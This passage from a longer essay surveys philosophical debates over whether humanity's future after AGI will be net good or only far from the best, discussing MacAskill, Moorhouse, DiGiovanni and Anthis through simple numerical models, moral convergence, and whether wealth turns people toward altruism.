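If cruelty and kindness are equally efficient, and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness (the top of MacAskill's range), then deliberate good would clearly outweigh deliberate harm at a 40 to 1 ratio of kindness to cruelty, but would only equal it at 10 to 1. Both ratios are guesses about averages, and if a single ruler controlled most resources, that ruler's character would matter far more.

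### Which arguments depend on giving suffering extra weight

Anthis groups the arguments for a negative future under six headings. He treats a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness as equal and opposite, so he thinks all six have some force even if suffering gets no special priority. But without that priority, it would be hard to use some of them to show that the future is net bad.

| Argument | Why the future might be bad | A reply | Is extra weight on suffering needed to reach "net bad"? |
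|---|---|---|---|
| Historical harms | People have a terrible record with animals and one another, and may treat unfamiliar minds as badly | The causes of past harm may disappear | No, if the record continues on a larger scale |
| Harmful intentions | Desires for power, status or revenge hurt others | Large institutions may frustrate bad intentions as well as good ones | Yes, if such harm is rare |
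| Evolution | Selection rewards whatever spreads, and may produce more suffering than happiness, as perhaps in wild animals | Observers may overestimate the suffering | No, if suffering really does predominate |
| Powerless patients | Beings that can suffer may be unable to protect themselves | Builders may avoid making workers that can suffer | No, if these beings are numerous and their lives are bad |
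| Threats | Actors may create suffering in order to extort concessions | Threats may seldom need carrying out | Yes, if actors seldom carry them out |
| Treadmills | People with great wealth can still be very unhappy | Their usual state may still be better than nothing | Yes, unless their usual state is below zero |

Anthis separates the moral claim that suffering matters more than happiness from the factual claim that suffering is easier to produce. If a joule of energy can create more suffering than happiness, the future could be bad even by the standards of someone who weighs the two equally. The most intense pain people can imagine tends to seem larger than the most intense pleasure. This might be true of all minds, or only of those that evolved to avoid injury. On the strictest moral views, where preventing suffering always comes first, the other arguments hardly matter.

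Anthis doubts that humanity's spread through space would be highly positive, so he prioritizes improving the quality of future lives over increasing their number.

DiGiovanni's critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz has a moral part and a factual part. The moral part concerns judging worlds by adding up everyone's welfare. In one hypothetical world, 10 billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 each, and no one suffers. In a second, 20 billion people experience nothing but agony, at −100 each, while a huge number of others have lives barely worth living, at 0.01 each. The first world totals one trillion. The agony in the second adds up to −2 trillion, so its total is higher than the first world's if it has more than 300 trillion of the barely good lives. The second world then counts as better, which philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

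Counting suffering ten times as heavily raises the required number of barely good lives only to 2,100 trillion. DiGiovanni therefore defends views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently extreme suffering. On such views, a future with trillions of joyful lives and a few million in agony is bad, however kind most people are. One awkward consequence is that these views can rank a mediocre world above a near-utopia with a tiny risk of one life in such agony. DiGiovanni acknowledges this but replies that tiny probabilities also cause problems for rival theories.

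Not all of DiGiovanni's factual arguments depend on these views. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to be better informed than we are and to have more time for moral reflection. DiGiovanni accepts that this could lead them to make a better future than we would, but argues that this future could still be bad.

Another of his arguments addresses people who think value is complex, meaning that a really good life needs many things at once, such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. Suffering seems simpler, since intense pain is terrible by itself. If a great future needs ten ingredients and each has an independent 80% chance of being present, the chance of getting all ten is only about 11%. The other futures may contain plenty of suffering and little of what makes life valuable. This argument doesn't require giving suffering extra weight, but it has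 little force for hedonists, who think pleasure is as simple as pain.

DiGiovanni also worries about wild animals. Cheap substitutes for meat could end factory farming with little effort, but helping wild animals would take a large coordinated project that many conservationists would oppose. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity spreads wildlife, or conscious simulations of it, across the equivalent of a million Earths, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals on average. Whether this is bad depends on whether their lives are worth living, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider very unclear.

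The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. DiGiovanni concedes that preventing extinction is probably good on utilitarian views that recognise a single kind of value and don't weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, so much of the dispute is about how seriously to take those views. DiGiovanni firmly opposes trying to bring about extinction and recommends working to make the future better if humanity survives.

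### The butcher, the brewer and the baker

Optimists can answer that self-interest has already done a great deal of good. Adam Smith observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner because it serves their own interests. Very few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago because trade and cooperation usually benefit everyone who takes part. If people after AGI get better at working out what is good for them, self-interest might increase wellbeing as it has increased wealth.

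Exchange protects those who have something to offer and can refuse a bad deal. When Adam Smith's butcher sells beef, he and his customer both gain, but the ox doesn't. Anthis makes a similar point about minds that other agents have created and always controlled, which may have no resources of their own to bargain with.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on convergence, hold this reply to a higher standard by asking whether people who pursued only their own good would produce a mostly-great future, not just a better world than ours. They find one combination of views on which self-interest might be enough. The first view is that a world's value is the total wellbeing in it. The second, which they call meta-ethical hedonism, is that goodness is a property of experiences, and that having a good experience makes a person more likely to recognise it as good. If both are true, selfish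 people might end up seeking the same experiences an altruist would want to create.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both views but don't think anyone should be confident in either. Even if both are correct, the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them and still be the same person, much as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish person would have no reason to create experiences that only someone else could enjoy.

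If either view is false, Forethought describes several ways in which self-interest and the overall good can separate:

- People may create too few happy lives, because those lives do nothing for them.
- They may create poor or miserable lives that are useful to them, such as digital servants.
- Some things, such as nature or beauty, may be valuable without being good for anyone.
- A gain to one person may make the world worse overall. Some egalitarians think this happens when people who are already well off become still better off, because inequality grows.
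- People may miss their own good. If only pleasant experience makes a life go well, the best life might be that of a machine for producing it, and many people would refuse to become one.

The last point shows why wealth is a poor model for wellbeing. Nearly everyone can see that money is useful, but people have argued for thousands of years about what makes a life good. Self-interest may not even be the best way to produce wealth, since a species that worked for global wealth as single-mindedly as termites might have produced more.

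Selfish people would still create some good things as means to other ends. Most large projects require knowledge and engineering, for example, which may be valuable in themselves. But selfish people would probably create far less of these things than people who valued them for their own sake, just as someone who only wants to be well read will end up with far fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

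### Net bad, or only far from the best

Most of the failures on that list would make the future less good than it could have been, but not worse than nothing. It would be worse than nothing only if powerful actors created enough suffering to outweigh the good in everyone's lives. If they are selfish but not cruel, the most likely source of that much suffering is probably miserable servants.

A simple model shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose each powerful person has a life worth 1 and owns a thousand digital servants. Each servant uses resources that could have supported a flourishing mind, also worth 1. The best use of all the resources would then be worth 1,001 per owner, counting the owner's life and a thousand flourishing minds.

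| Servants' average welfare | Total value per owner | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| −0.001 | 0 | 0% |
| −0.01 | −9 | −0.9% |
| −0.01, except for ten minds that flourish | 1.1 | 0.1% |

A tiny change in how the servants feel turns a net-good future into a net-bad one. A little generosity can make it net good again, as in the last row, where the owner lets 1% of the minds flourish. If bad lives count ten times as heavily, the break-even point for the servants' welfare moves from −0.001 to −0.0001. In every row, the future achieves at most about 1% of the best possible value. The pessimistic case therefore gives much stronger reason to think that a selfish future would be far from the best than to think it would be net bad.

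Both results depend on the moral view that the model assumes. If someone sees no value in adding happy people, then the owners' failure to create flourishing minds is no loss to them, and a selfish future could be close to the best possible if the servants felt nothing. For them, the chance of a net-bad future is the more important half of the pessimists' case.

Nobody has much evidence about what that chance is. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts approaches chance after about five years, whereas arguments about the long-term future often assume that lives will be good for millions of years. The rarity of sadism is at least some reason to expect more deliberate kindness than deliberate cruelty, so the strongest version of the argument goes too far when it concludes from our ignorance that good and bad futures are equally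 likely and the expected value is zero. That conclusion is more reasonable for the average welfare of digital servants, because nobody knows whether such minds are possible and the best precedent for their welfare is that of chickens.

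## The view that good intentions would still miss most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if the people with power after AGI wanted everyone to flourish and had the means to bring it about, they would probably still miss most of the value within their reach. One reason is that the best futures are a narrow target, so a society is unlikely to reach one by accident. The other is that people who want to do good are unlikely to agree closely enough on what is good, or to care enough about it once they know.

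### How one mistake can cost most of the value

Someone with good health, close friends and an interesting job can still have a poor life because of severe depression. Forethought suggests that whole societies may work similarly. If so, the value of a future is more like the product of several factors than their sum.

Suppose a future's value is the product of ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If every factor scores 0.9, the future is worth about 0.35. That is well short of mostly-great, even though the society did very well on every factor. To get past 0.5, each factor would need to score more than 0.93.

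When a future's value is the product of several factors, one serious mistake can reduce it more than ten small ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six factors, which score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. They also consider five factors whose scores are set by chance, with every score between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is then 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

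The factors might include how many people exist, what people take a good life to be, how they treat digital minds and who gets the resources of space. On many of these issues, no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds may live much worse lives than they could have. But if digital minds get full rights, including votes, they may multiply until they outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. An environmentalist might want to leave most galaxies untouched, but someone who prefers a planet of flourishing people to a barren rock would think that wastes nearly everything.

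History provides some evidence that decent people can make enormous mistakes without noticing. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims saw nothing wrong. Many people think something comparable is happening now, though they disagree about what. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases.

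The numbers in the model depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. Moorhouse notes in the comments under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), his summary with MacAskill, that if the factors are correlated, the expected value of the future can be much higher even though no factor is better on average. For example, if the five random factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.03. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population size too. So the model shows how a target could be narrow, but it doesn't measure how narrow the real one is.

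In the same comments, Shulman also argued that if value depends on a great many fragile factors, people who try to improve the future will still get most of them wrong. They might raise its value tenfold, from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, but that is still almost nothing. He thinks much more is at stake in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would lead people to get things right, provided no whimsical dictator prevents it. MacAskill replied that the objection holds if there are a hundred factors but perhaps not if there are five, and that some efforts could improve all the factors together.

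### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, though the reasons differ from view to view.

Linear views are fussy because a mostly-great future would have to use most of the reachable galaxies, and use them in almost exactly the right way. Some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and on a linear view the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. If that arrangement is far better than nearly all the alternatives, a future that repeats a slightly different one would have little value compared with the best future.

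Forethought gives some evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill think Russell was probably exaggerating, and people's memories of their best moments are weak evidence about what unfamiliar minds could feel. But someone who doesn't know how much the options vary should give some weight to the possibility that a few are vastly better than the rest.

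Other people think that value is bounded, meaning that it can't exceed some limit however large and happy a civilisation becomes. This view is easy to satisfy if a common-sense utopia would already be close to the limit, which depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity can only change the total slightly. Over such a small range, any smooth curve is nearly straight, so in practice the view is linear again.

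If the limit instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. It might count them separately, with a limit on each. If one star system of utopia gets us more than halfway to the limit on good, then one star system of equivalent misery does the same for the limit on bad. A civilisation could fill ten thousand billion billion star systems with joy, leave that misery in just one, and still be worth less than 0.5.

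The other way is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This does produce an easygoing view, but a strange one. For example, a future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out many millions of galaxies of happiness would be no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly-great. Views of this kind may also favour extinction, because if there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

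A commenter proposed multiplying average welfare by a function that levels off as the population grows. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, and that it does stop one extra utopia from tipping the balance. But it too must apply only to the difference humanity makes, and it probably also makes extinction look attractive.

MacAskill has since developed a bounded view, which he described to 80,000 Hours in 2026. On this "saturation view", each further copy of a life adds less value than the one before, and a life that closely resembles existing ones also adds less value. He compares the possible kinds of life to an unlit colour wheel, which the best future would light up completely instead of making one spot ever brighter.

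This view changes which futures would capture most of the value, but it may not increase the number that do. A society of countless identical blissful minds, which might be ideal on a linear view, would miss most of the value. MacAskill says the view could be nearly linear until populations become extremely large. He doesn't claim that it is the best view, and he finds its treatment of suffering the least appealing part, because each further copy of the same agony would matter less.

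A common-sense utopia might still be good enough for someone who is unsure which view is right. If they divide their confidence equally between three views, on which it is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, its average value is 0.53, which just qualifies as mostly-great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap should count for more on the unbounded view, which would lower the average. They also say that such comparisons are very hard and that they don't want to draw strong conclusions from them. A reader confident in an easygoing view has good reason to resist the whole argument, though few such views seem to avoid serious problems.

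### Why a narrow target doesn't guarantee failure

An outcome can be a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be easy to reach if something is steering towards it. Hardly any of the ways to shape a lump of metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes every day. Natural selection has produced wings more than once, even though very few possible genomes code for working ones.

Forethought compares the search for a mostly-great future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close. It can also reach a small, distant island if it has good navigation, or if it can send out smaller boats so that not everyone has to get there. Good navigation stands for moral convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are motivated to act on it. The smaller boats stand for a minority who find the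 correct view and bargain with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this second route is more promising.

If convergence is likely, who is in charge matters much less. Even a dictator might work out what was best, come to want it, and use absolute power to achieve it. MacAskill is surprised by how many people believe something like this, including some who don't think there are objective moral facts (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*).

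### Present agreement and past progress

Nearly everyone thinks that health, wealth and freedom are good, whatever their religion or philosophy. But these things are instrumentally valuable, which means they help people get whatever else they want. For example, hedonists think a good life consists of pleasant experiences, while preference theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Both groups will support a new hospital, because illness prevents people from having pleasant experiences and from getting what they want.

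The agreement may end once everyone is healthy and rich and each side can pursue its final aims directly. A hedonist with advanced technology might create minds that are in constant bliss but hardly want anything. A preference theorist might see almost no value in these minds and consider creating them a disaster, even after agreeing with the hedonist about many earlier improvements to the world.

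Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church practised and defended polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If groups no longer needed one another's trade or approval, they would have less reason to conform.

Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who start in the same place will still be near each other after each walks ten metres, but could be very far apart after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. In this model, a hundred times as much reflection would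 make the expected distance ten times as large.

The random walk comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Mathematicians who start with different hunches tend to agree after enough work, because a proof convinces nearly everyone who follows it. The two sides disagree about whether ethics has anything like proofs, so the comparison illustrates the pessimistic answer but doesn't give much evidence for it.

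Optimists can also point to moral progress. Most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and even dictatorships usually pretend to be democratic. In the World Values Survey, societies move from traditional towards secular values and put more weight on self-expression as they industrialise and grow richer. If these changes happened because people became wiser, they might continue.

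Moorhouse and MacAskill are cautious about reading too much into the trend. We got our values from the same history we are judging, so of course it seems to have moved in the right direction. They offer three other explanations for why values have converged:

- It may have been an accident. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, people might now be admiring the spread of authoritarian values.
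- Liberal and egalitarian societies may have done better economically. That advantage could disappear after AGI, when human labour may have no economic value.
- Global trade and the fear of war may have rewarded countries for adopting similar values.

None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further progress, though growing wisdom may also have contributed alongside one or more of them. Even if it did, the progress so far has been in the easier cases, since many victims of past injustices could protest.

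A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that even if most people never care much about moral truth, the few who do could gradually persuade the rest. Moorhouse worried that the most persuasive ideas might not be the true ones. The commenter answered that even a slight tendency for people to be persuaded by the truth would have some effect, unless false ideas were systematically more persuasive. This seems right if there is plenty of time, but it is less reassuring if people make the most important decisions within a few decades of AGI and can't undo them.

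### What superintelligent advisers could change

Human philosophers may not be very good at ethics. Forethought quotes Nick Bostrom, who compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. AI systems could do much better. A person might be able to run billions of simulations of their own moral reflection, each starting from different assumptions and lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

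This would resolve some disagreements. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society, and a good enough forecast could settle the matter. AI advisers could also point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. But two people who agreed on all the facts and made no mistakes could still reach different conclusions because they started from different moral intuitions.

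Many people might also limit what they ask. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and then ask how to put it into practice. A devout ruler could ask a superintelligent AI how to spread the faith without asking whether it was true. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that believers might go further and control what information they saw, or alter their own minds so they never considered an alternative.

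Others might ask an open question and ignore the answer. Suppose an AI concluded that eating meat was terrible, or that we should fill space with happy digital minds. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* points out that the world might not listen. The AI's reasons might also be very hard to convey. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them in an afternoon, just as online privacy would be hard to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

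In the 2026 interview, MacAskill called this lack of motivation the most likely way for convergence to fail. People can accept the arguments for vegetarianism or giving to charity without changing their behavior. Very few spend much time or money looking for arguments against their own moral views.

That evidence comes from how people respond to other people. They might respond differently to an AI adviser that had been right about their health, their money and their marriage for twenty years. In the same interview, MacAskill says he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI, and he thinks many don't hold strong views and would be happy to take its guidance. If billions of people consulted a few similar models, their values could converge quite quickly, but the advice they converged on might reflect the choices of a handful of AI companies more than the truth.

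### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is that it is unlikely whether moral realism or moral antirealism is true. Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and moral antirealism denies this.

If moral realism is true, strong arguments might lead everyone to converge on the same moral facts. But those facts needn't resemble anything people already want. The correct ethics could seem as alien to us as our concern for animals would seem to a wolf, so even people who discovered it might not act on it.

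How this would happen depends on the connection between moral beliefs and motivation. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at all reluctant to do it. If they are right, a whole society could agree on the correct moral view and ignore it. Internalists think sincere moral beliefs always motivate people to some extent. If so, learning the moral truth would change what people did, which gives them a reason to avoid learning it. For example, some people may dislike hearing about their duty to give to charity because they suspect they would find the argument convincing.

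If antirealism is true, the difficulty is reaching agreement. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another, for you, if you prefer it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. Your neighbour could hope that everyone came to share theirs instead, and you couldn't both get what you hoped for.

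More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what people would want after some ideal process of reflection. Convergence would still be possible if everyone's reflection led to the same values. But people would have to choose how to reflect, and a subjectivist can't say that one way is objectively correct without giving up the main reason for being a subjectivist. People may differ in whether they trust strong intuitions or prefer simple theories, and in whether they follow an argument far from their present values or stop when its conclusions seem repugnant.

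The content of ethics leaves even more questions open. Moorhouse and MacAskill call them "free parameters", meaning settings that logic and evidence don't fix. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest possible total of pleasure, would still have to decide which kinds of mind produce pleasure most efficiently. They would also have to decide which experience is best, out of an enormous range that humans have mostly never had. People who also value knowledge or beauty would have to decide how to trade these against pleasure, and exactly how quickly each good has diminishing returns. If two people faced twenty such questions and had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all of them about 12% of the time.

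The popular middle position that humans will converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems therefore looks weak. Shared human nature may make us all value friendship, but it probably isn't precise enough to make us all choose the same use for a galaxy. If people do reach the same answer, the cause is more likely to be the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and either could affect other thinking beings too.

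The antirealist half of the dilemma is stronger than the realist half. On the realist side, Moorhouse and MacAskill show that people might ignore the moral truth, but not how likely that is. They accept that convergence is more likely if realism is true, and people do sometimes make great sacrifices for their moral beliefs. The antirealist side gives a better reason to expect disagreement, but relies on the claim that the target is narrow. If most people's values turned out to be easygoing after reflection, people could disagree about all twenty questions and still be happy with one another's futures.

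### Small differences and hard optimisation

People often confuse the claim that reflection doesn't lead to agreement with value fragility. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very hard will have little value by the other's standards. Either claim could be true without the other, because the first is about which values people end up with and the second is about what happens when they act on them.

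| | Reflection leads people to the same values | Reflection leaves people with different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Small differences matter greatly** | Whoever rules, the future goes well if they reflect first, but a ruler who acts too soon could waste nearly everything | Most futures are poor by most people's standards |
| **Small differences matter little** | Nearly any well-meaning ruler would do | People disagree but can be content with one another's futures |

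Moorhouse and MacAskill's position belongs in the top right. To reject it, someone needs to dispute only one of the two claims.

How fragile values are depends on how hard people optimise. The hedonist and the preference theorist would run similar hospitals, and their disagreement becomes serious only when they can redesign minds and fill galaxies with them. A value-optimiser with one simple goal might well do that. Someone who wanted many different things, and thought there were limits on how to treat others in pursuing them, might never push any one goal that far. Most people today are more like the second person. It is an open question whether they would stay that way if they had AI systems to carry out their wishes and millions of times more wealth.

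### How much of the value MacAskill expects

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth. So although Forethought's essay is pessimistic about convergence, it is more hopeful than the book.

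His estimate rises from below 1% to above 5% mainly because a minority with the correct view might be able to bargain with everyone else. The estimate leaves out s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this omission a big caveat, and including those risks could lower the figure considerably.

An expected value of 5–10% of what is possible is an average, and a typical future could achieve much less. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* gives a simple model in which humanity has a 10% chance of a near-best future if it survives, and every other future is only 1% as good. If the near-best future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.1 + 0.009, or about 0.11. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the chance of a near-best future, while the typical future is worth only 0.01.

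MacAskill still held the main position in 2026, though he sounded very uncertain about convergence. He told 80,000 Hours that large parts of humanity might reach the same moral view, or that all eight billion people might end up with different ones. He was somewhat sympathetic to the first, more hopeful possibility, but only if something like moral realism is true. He had also become more optimistic because of a new idea about how people who care only slightly about a common good might all agree to fund it, but he didn't want to rely on it much because its premises are controversial.

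Moorhouse discussed the essays that April during a discussion week on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he described several ways someone could still expect a great future. For example, they might trust society to find out what is valuable, or care mostly about their own part of the universe and expect the rest to avoid anything repugnant. He thought these views were harder to defend than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

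### Worse than nothing, or wonderful anyway

The product model can't represent a future worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this. If a society mistreated both digital minds and animals and scored −0.5 on each, multiplying the scores would wrongly give a positive result, +0.25. A better model would count bad things separately, including the miserable digital servants that pessimists worry about.

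A participant in the 2026 discussion thread thought the essays assumed the future would be good by default, and suggested assuming instead that it would be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore. In the comments under his *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill had agreed that survival could turn out to be bad, and added that a world that only narrowly avoids disaster is probably going badly in other ways too.

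MacAskill is less worried about wild animals, which DiGiovanni fears humanity will spread to other planets. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital minds could use far more of it than animals could. He therefore expects digital minds to outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. If he is right, whether the future is better than nothing depends much more on how those minds live than on what happens to wild animals.

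Other critics think the position is too gloomy. Moorhouse himself wrote of a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill measure the future. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. MacAskill makes a similar comparison with Cockaigne, the medieval dream of a land with endless food and sex where nobody grew old. Medieval peasants might think people in rich countries already live there, though modern societies are far from perfect.

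One commenter in the thread accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned whether we should aim for them. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect us to miss, the commenter argued, people might do better to improve their institutions and moral habits and let the future get better gradually. This may differ little in practice from what MacAskill recommends. He is wary of blueprints for utopia and favours "viatopia", a society that is in a good position to work out where to go next. He compares it to a lost traveller who climbs to higher ground before choosing a path.

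Someone who only wanted a better future might gladly accept an offer to make a common-sense utopia permanent. MacAskill would presumably refuse unless later generations could still change course, since he thinks they might discover that they were missing nearly all of the possible value.

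## Whether great wealth turns people toward altruism

People who accept the case for giving to charity often keep nearly all their money anyway, but they might give away a larger share if they were much richer. Someone on an ordinary income who cares a little about strangers usually has more urgent uses for the next dollar, such as rent. If they owned a galaxy, they would run out of urgent uses almost at once, and they might then use the rest to do good, even if their wish to do so was weak.

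Forethought's essay on convergence sets out an argument that great wealth turns people toward altruism. Returns usually diminish quickly on selfish spending and much more slowly on altruistic spending, since saving the thousandth child from malaria matters about as much as saving the first. So past some level of wealth, we should expect people to spend nearly all further money on altruism.

### The wealth at which spending switches

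We can replace the copies of oneself in the earlier model with altruism. Someone gets a value of √*c* from spending *c* dollars on comforts, and 0.0001*a* from giving away *a* dollars. The next dollar of comforts is worth 1/(2√*c*), so the person gives nothing until that falls to 0.0001, the value of giving a dollar away, which happens at *c* = $25 million. Every dollar after that goes to altruism, so a person with total wealth *W* above $25 million gives away a share of 1 − $25 million/*W*.

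Weaker altruism only raises the level of wealth at which the switch happens. If the person cared a tenth as much, the switch would come at 100 times the wealth, or $2.5 billion. Someone with $100 trillion would still give away more than 99.99% of it.

Suppose the same person also likes monuments to themselves, and that each dollar spent on monuments is worth 0.0002 to them, however many they already have. They will spend their first $6.25 million on comforts and every later dollar on monuments. However rich they become, they will never give anything away, because a dollar spent on monuments is always worth twice as much to them as a dollar spent on altruism.

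| Total wealth | Share to altruism, without monuments | Share to altruism, with monuments | Share to monuments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| $100 million | 75% | 0% | 94% |
| $1 billion | 97.5% | 0% | 99.4% |
| $100 billion | 99.98% | 0% | 99.99% |

So the abundance argument also needs the premise that altruism is the strongest of the wants that never run out. Altruism would still get nothing if monuments were worth 0.00011 per dollar. If altruism were slightly stronger than the desire for monuments, it would get everything beyond the first $25 million.

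Real people are probably less extreme, because this all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that both wants are exactly linear. If, leaving comforts aside, a person values monuments and altruism at the square root of what they spend on each, with monuments still counting double, they will spend four times as much on monuments as on altruism, so altruism gets 20%. If returns diminish more slowly, with each want valued at spending to the power 0.9, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and altruism gets about 0.1%. In both cases, the split stays the same however rich the person becomes.

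Forethought's note on moral public goods reaches a similar result with a different argument. It treats a person as two agents, one selfish and one altruistic, who bargain over a shared budget. If returns diminish in the same way for both, each gets a fixed share of the budget, whatever its size. If the altruistic agent's returns are linear and the selfish agent's diminish, the altruistic share grows with wealth. Fixed shares seem to fit how people give today. Donors rarely start giving a much larger fraction of their income when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought.

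### Selfish wants without a limit

Forethought's essay suggests that people might also want rank, such as having more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Rank seems more likely to matter than monuments, copies of oneself or a collection of galaxies, because people already compete for it. If two owners each want the larger collection, every purchase by one gives the other a reason to buy more, so they can spend any amount of money without either being satisfied.

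Some linear wants are neither selfish nor aimed at the good as such. For example, a ruler might want as many people as possible to practise a particular religion. The ruler would gain nothing personally and might think of this as charity, but whether it did any good would depend on the religion.

An optimist can fairly reply that hardly anyone today wants a galaxy full of copies of themselves. Most people would probably find the idea pointless or embarrassing. But nobody has had the option, and people's tastes change when new things become available. Forethought concludes that the argument suggests altruism will get a larger share of resources in future than it does now, but isn't strong evidence that altruism will get most of them.

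### What the very rich give now

The very rich do not give away most of what they have, though we would expect them to if wealth by itself turned people toward altruism. Forethought's essay finds very little correlation today between how rich people are and the proportion they give, and says the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. It estimates the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5% without reducing the principal. Billionaires give about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income.

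Their wealth has grown since. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires worth a combined $20.1 trillion in March 2026, up $4 trillion in a year, according to Bernama's *GLOBAL BILLIONAIRE WEALTH TOPS US$20 TRILLION AS FORBES LIST HITS RECORD 3,428* (2026). But Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) reports 3,795 billionaires worth $15.1 trillion in 2025.

Worldwide giving by billionaires is harder to measure, but American figures put rough limits on it. Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca donirala svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026), a Bosnian edition of the magazine's yearly survey, reports that the 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion over their lifetimes, up $47 billion in a year. The survey's percentages imply that the 400 are worth about $8 trillion, so the year's giving was about 12% of the return on their wealth, assuming a 5% return. If all other billionaires gave at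 that rate, the worldwide share would also be 12%. If the others gave nothing, it would be about 5% using Forbes's estimate of all billionaires' wealth, or 6% using Altrata's. Forethought's estimate is therefore near the bottom of the range, but even at 12%, billionaires keep most of the return.

| Group | Wealth | Giving in a year | Giving as a share of wealth | Giving as a share of a 5% return |
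|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires worldwide (Forethought's estimate) | $16 trillion | $50 billion | 0.3% | 6% |
| People worth $30 million or more (Altrata, 2025) | $63.8 trillion | $250 billion | 0.4% | 8% |
| The 400 richest Americans (Forbes, 2026) | about $8 trillion | $47 billion | 0.6% | 12% |
| The ten richest Americans (Zucman, 2018) | – | – | 0.94% | 19% |

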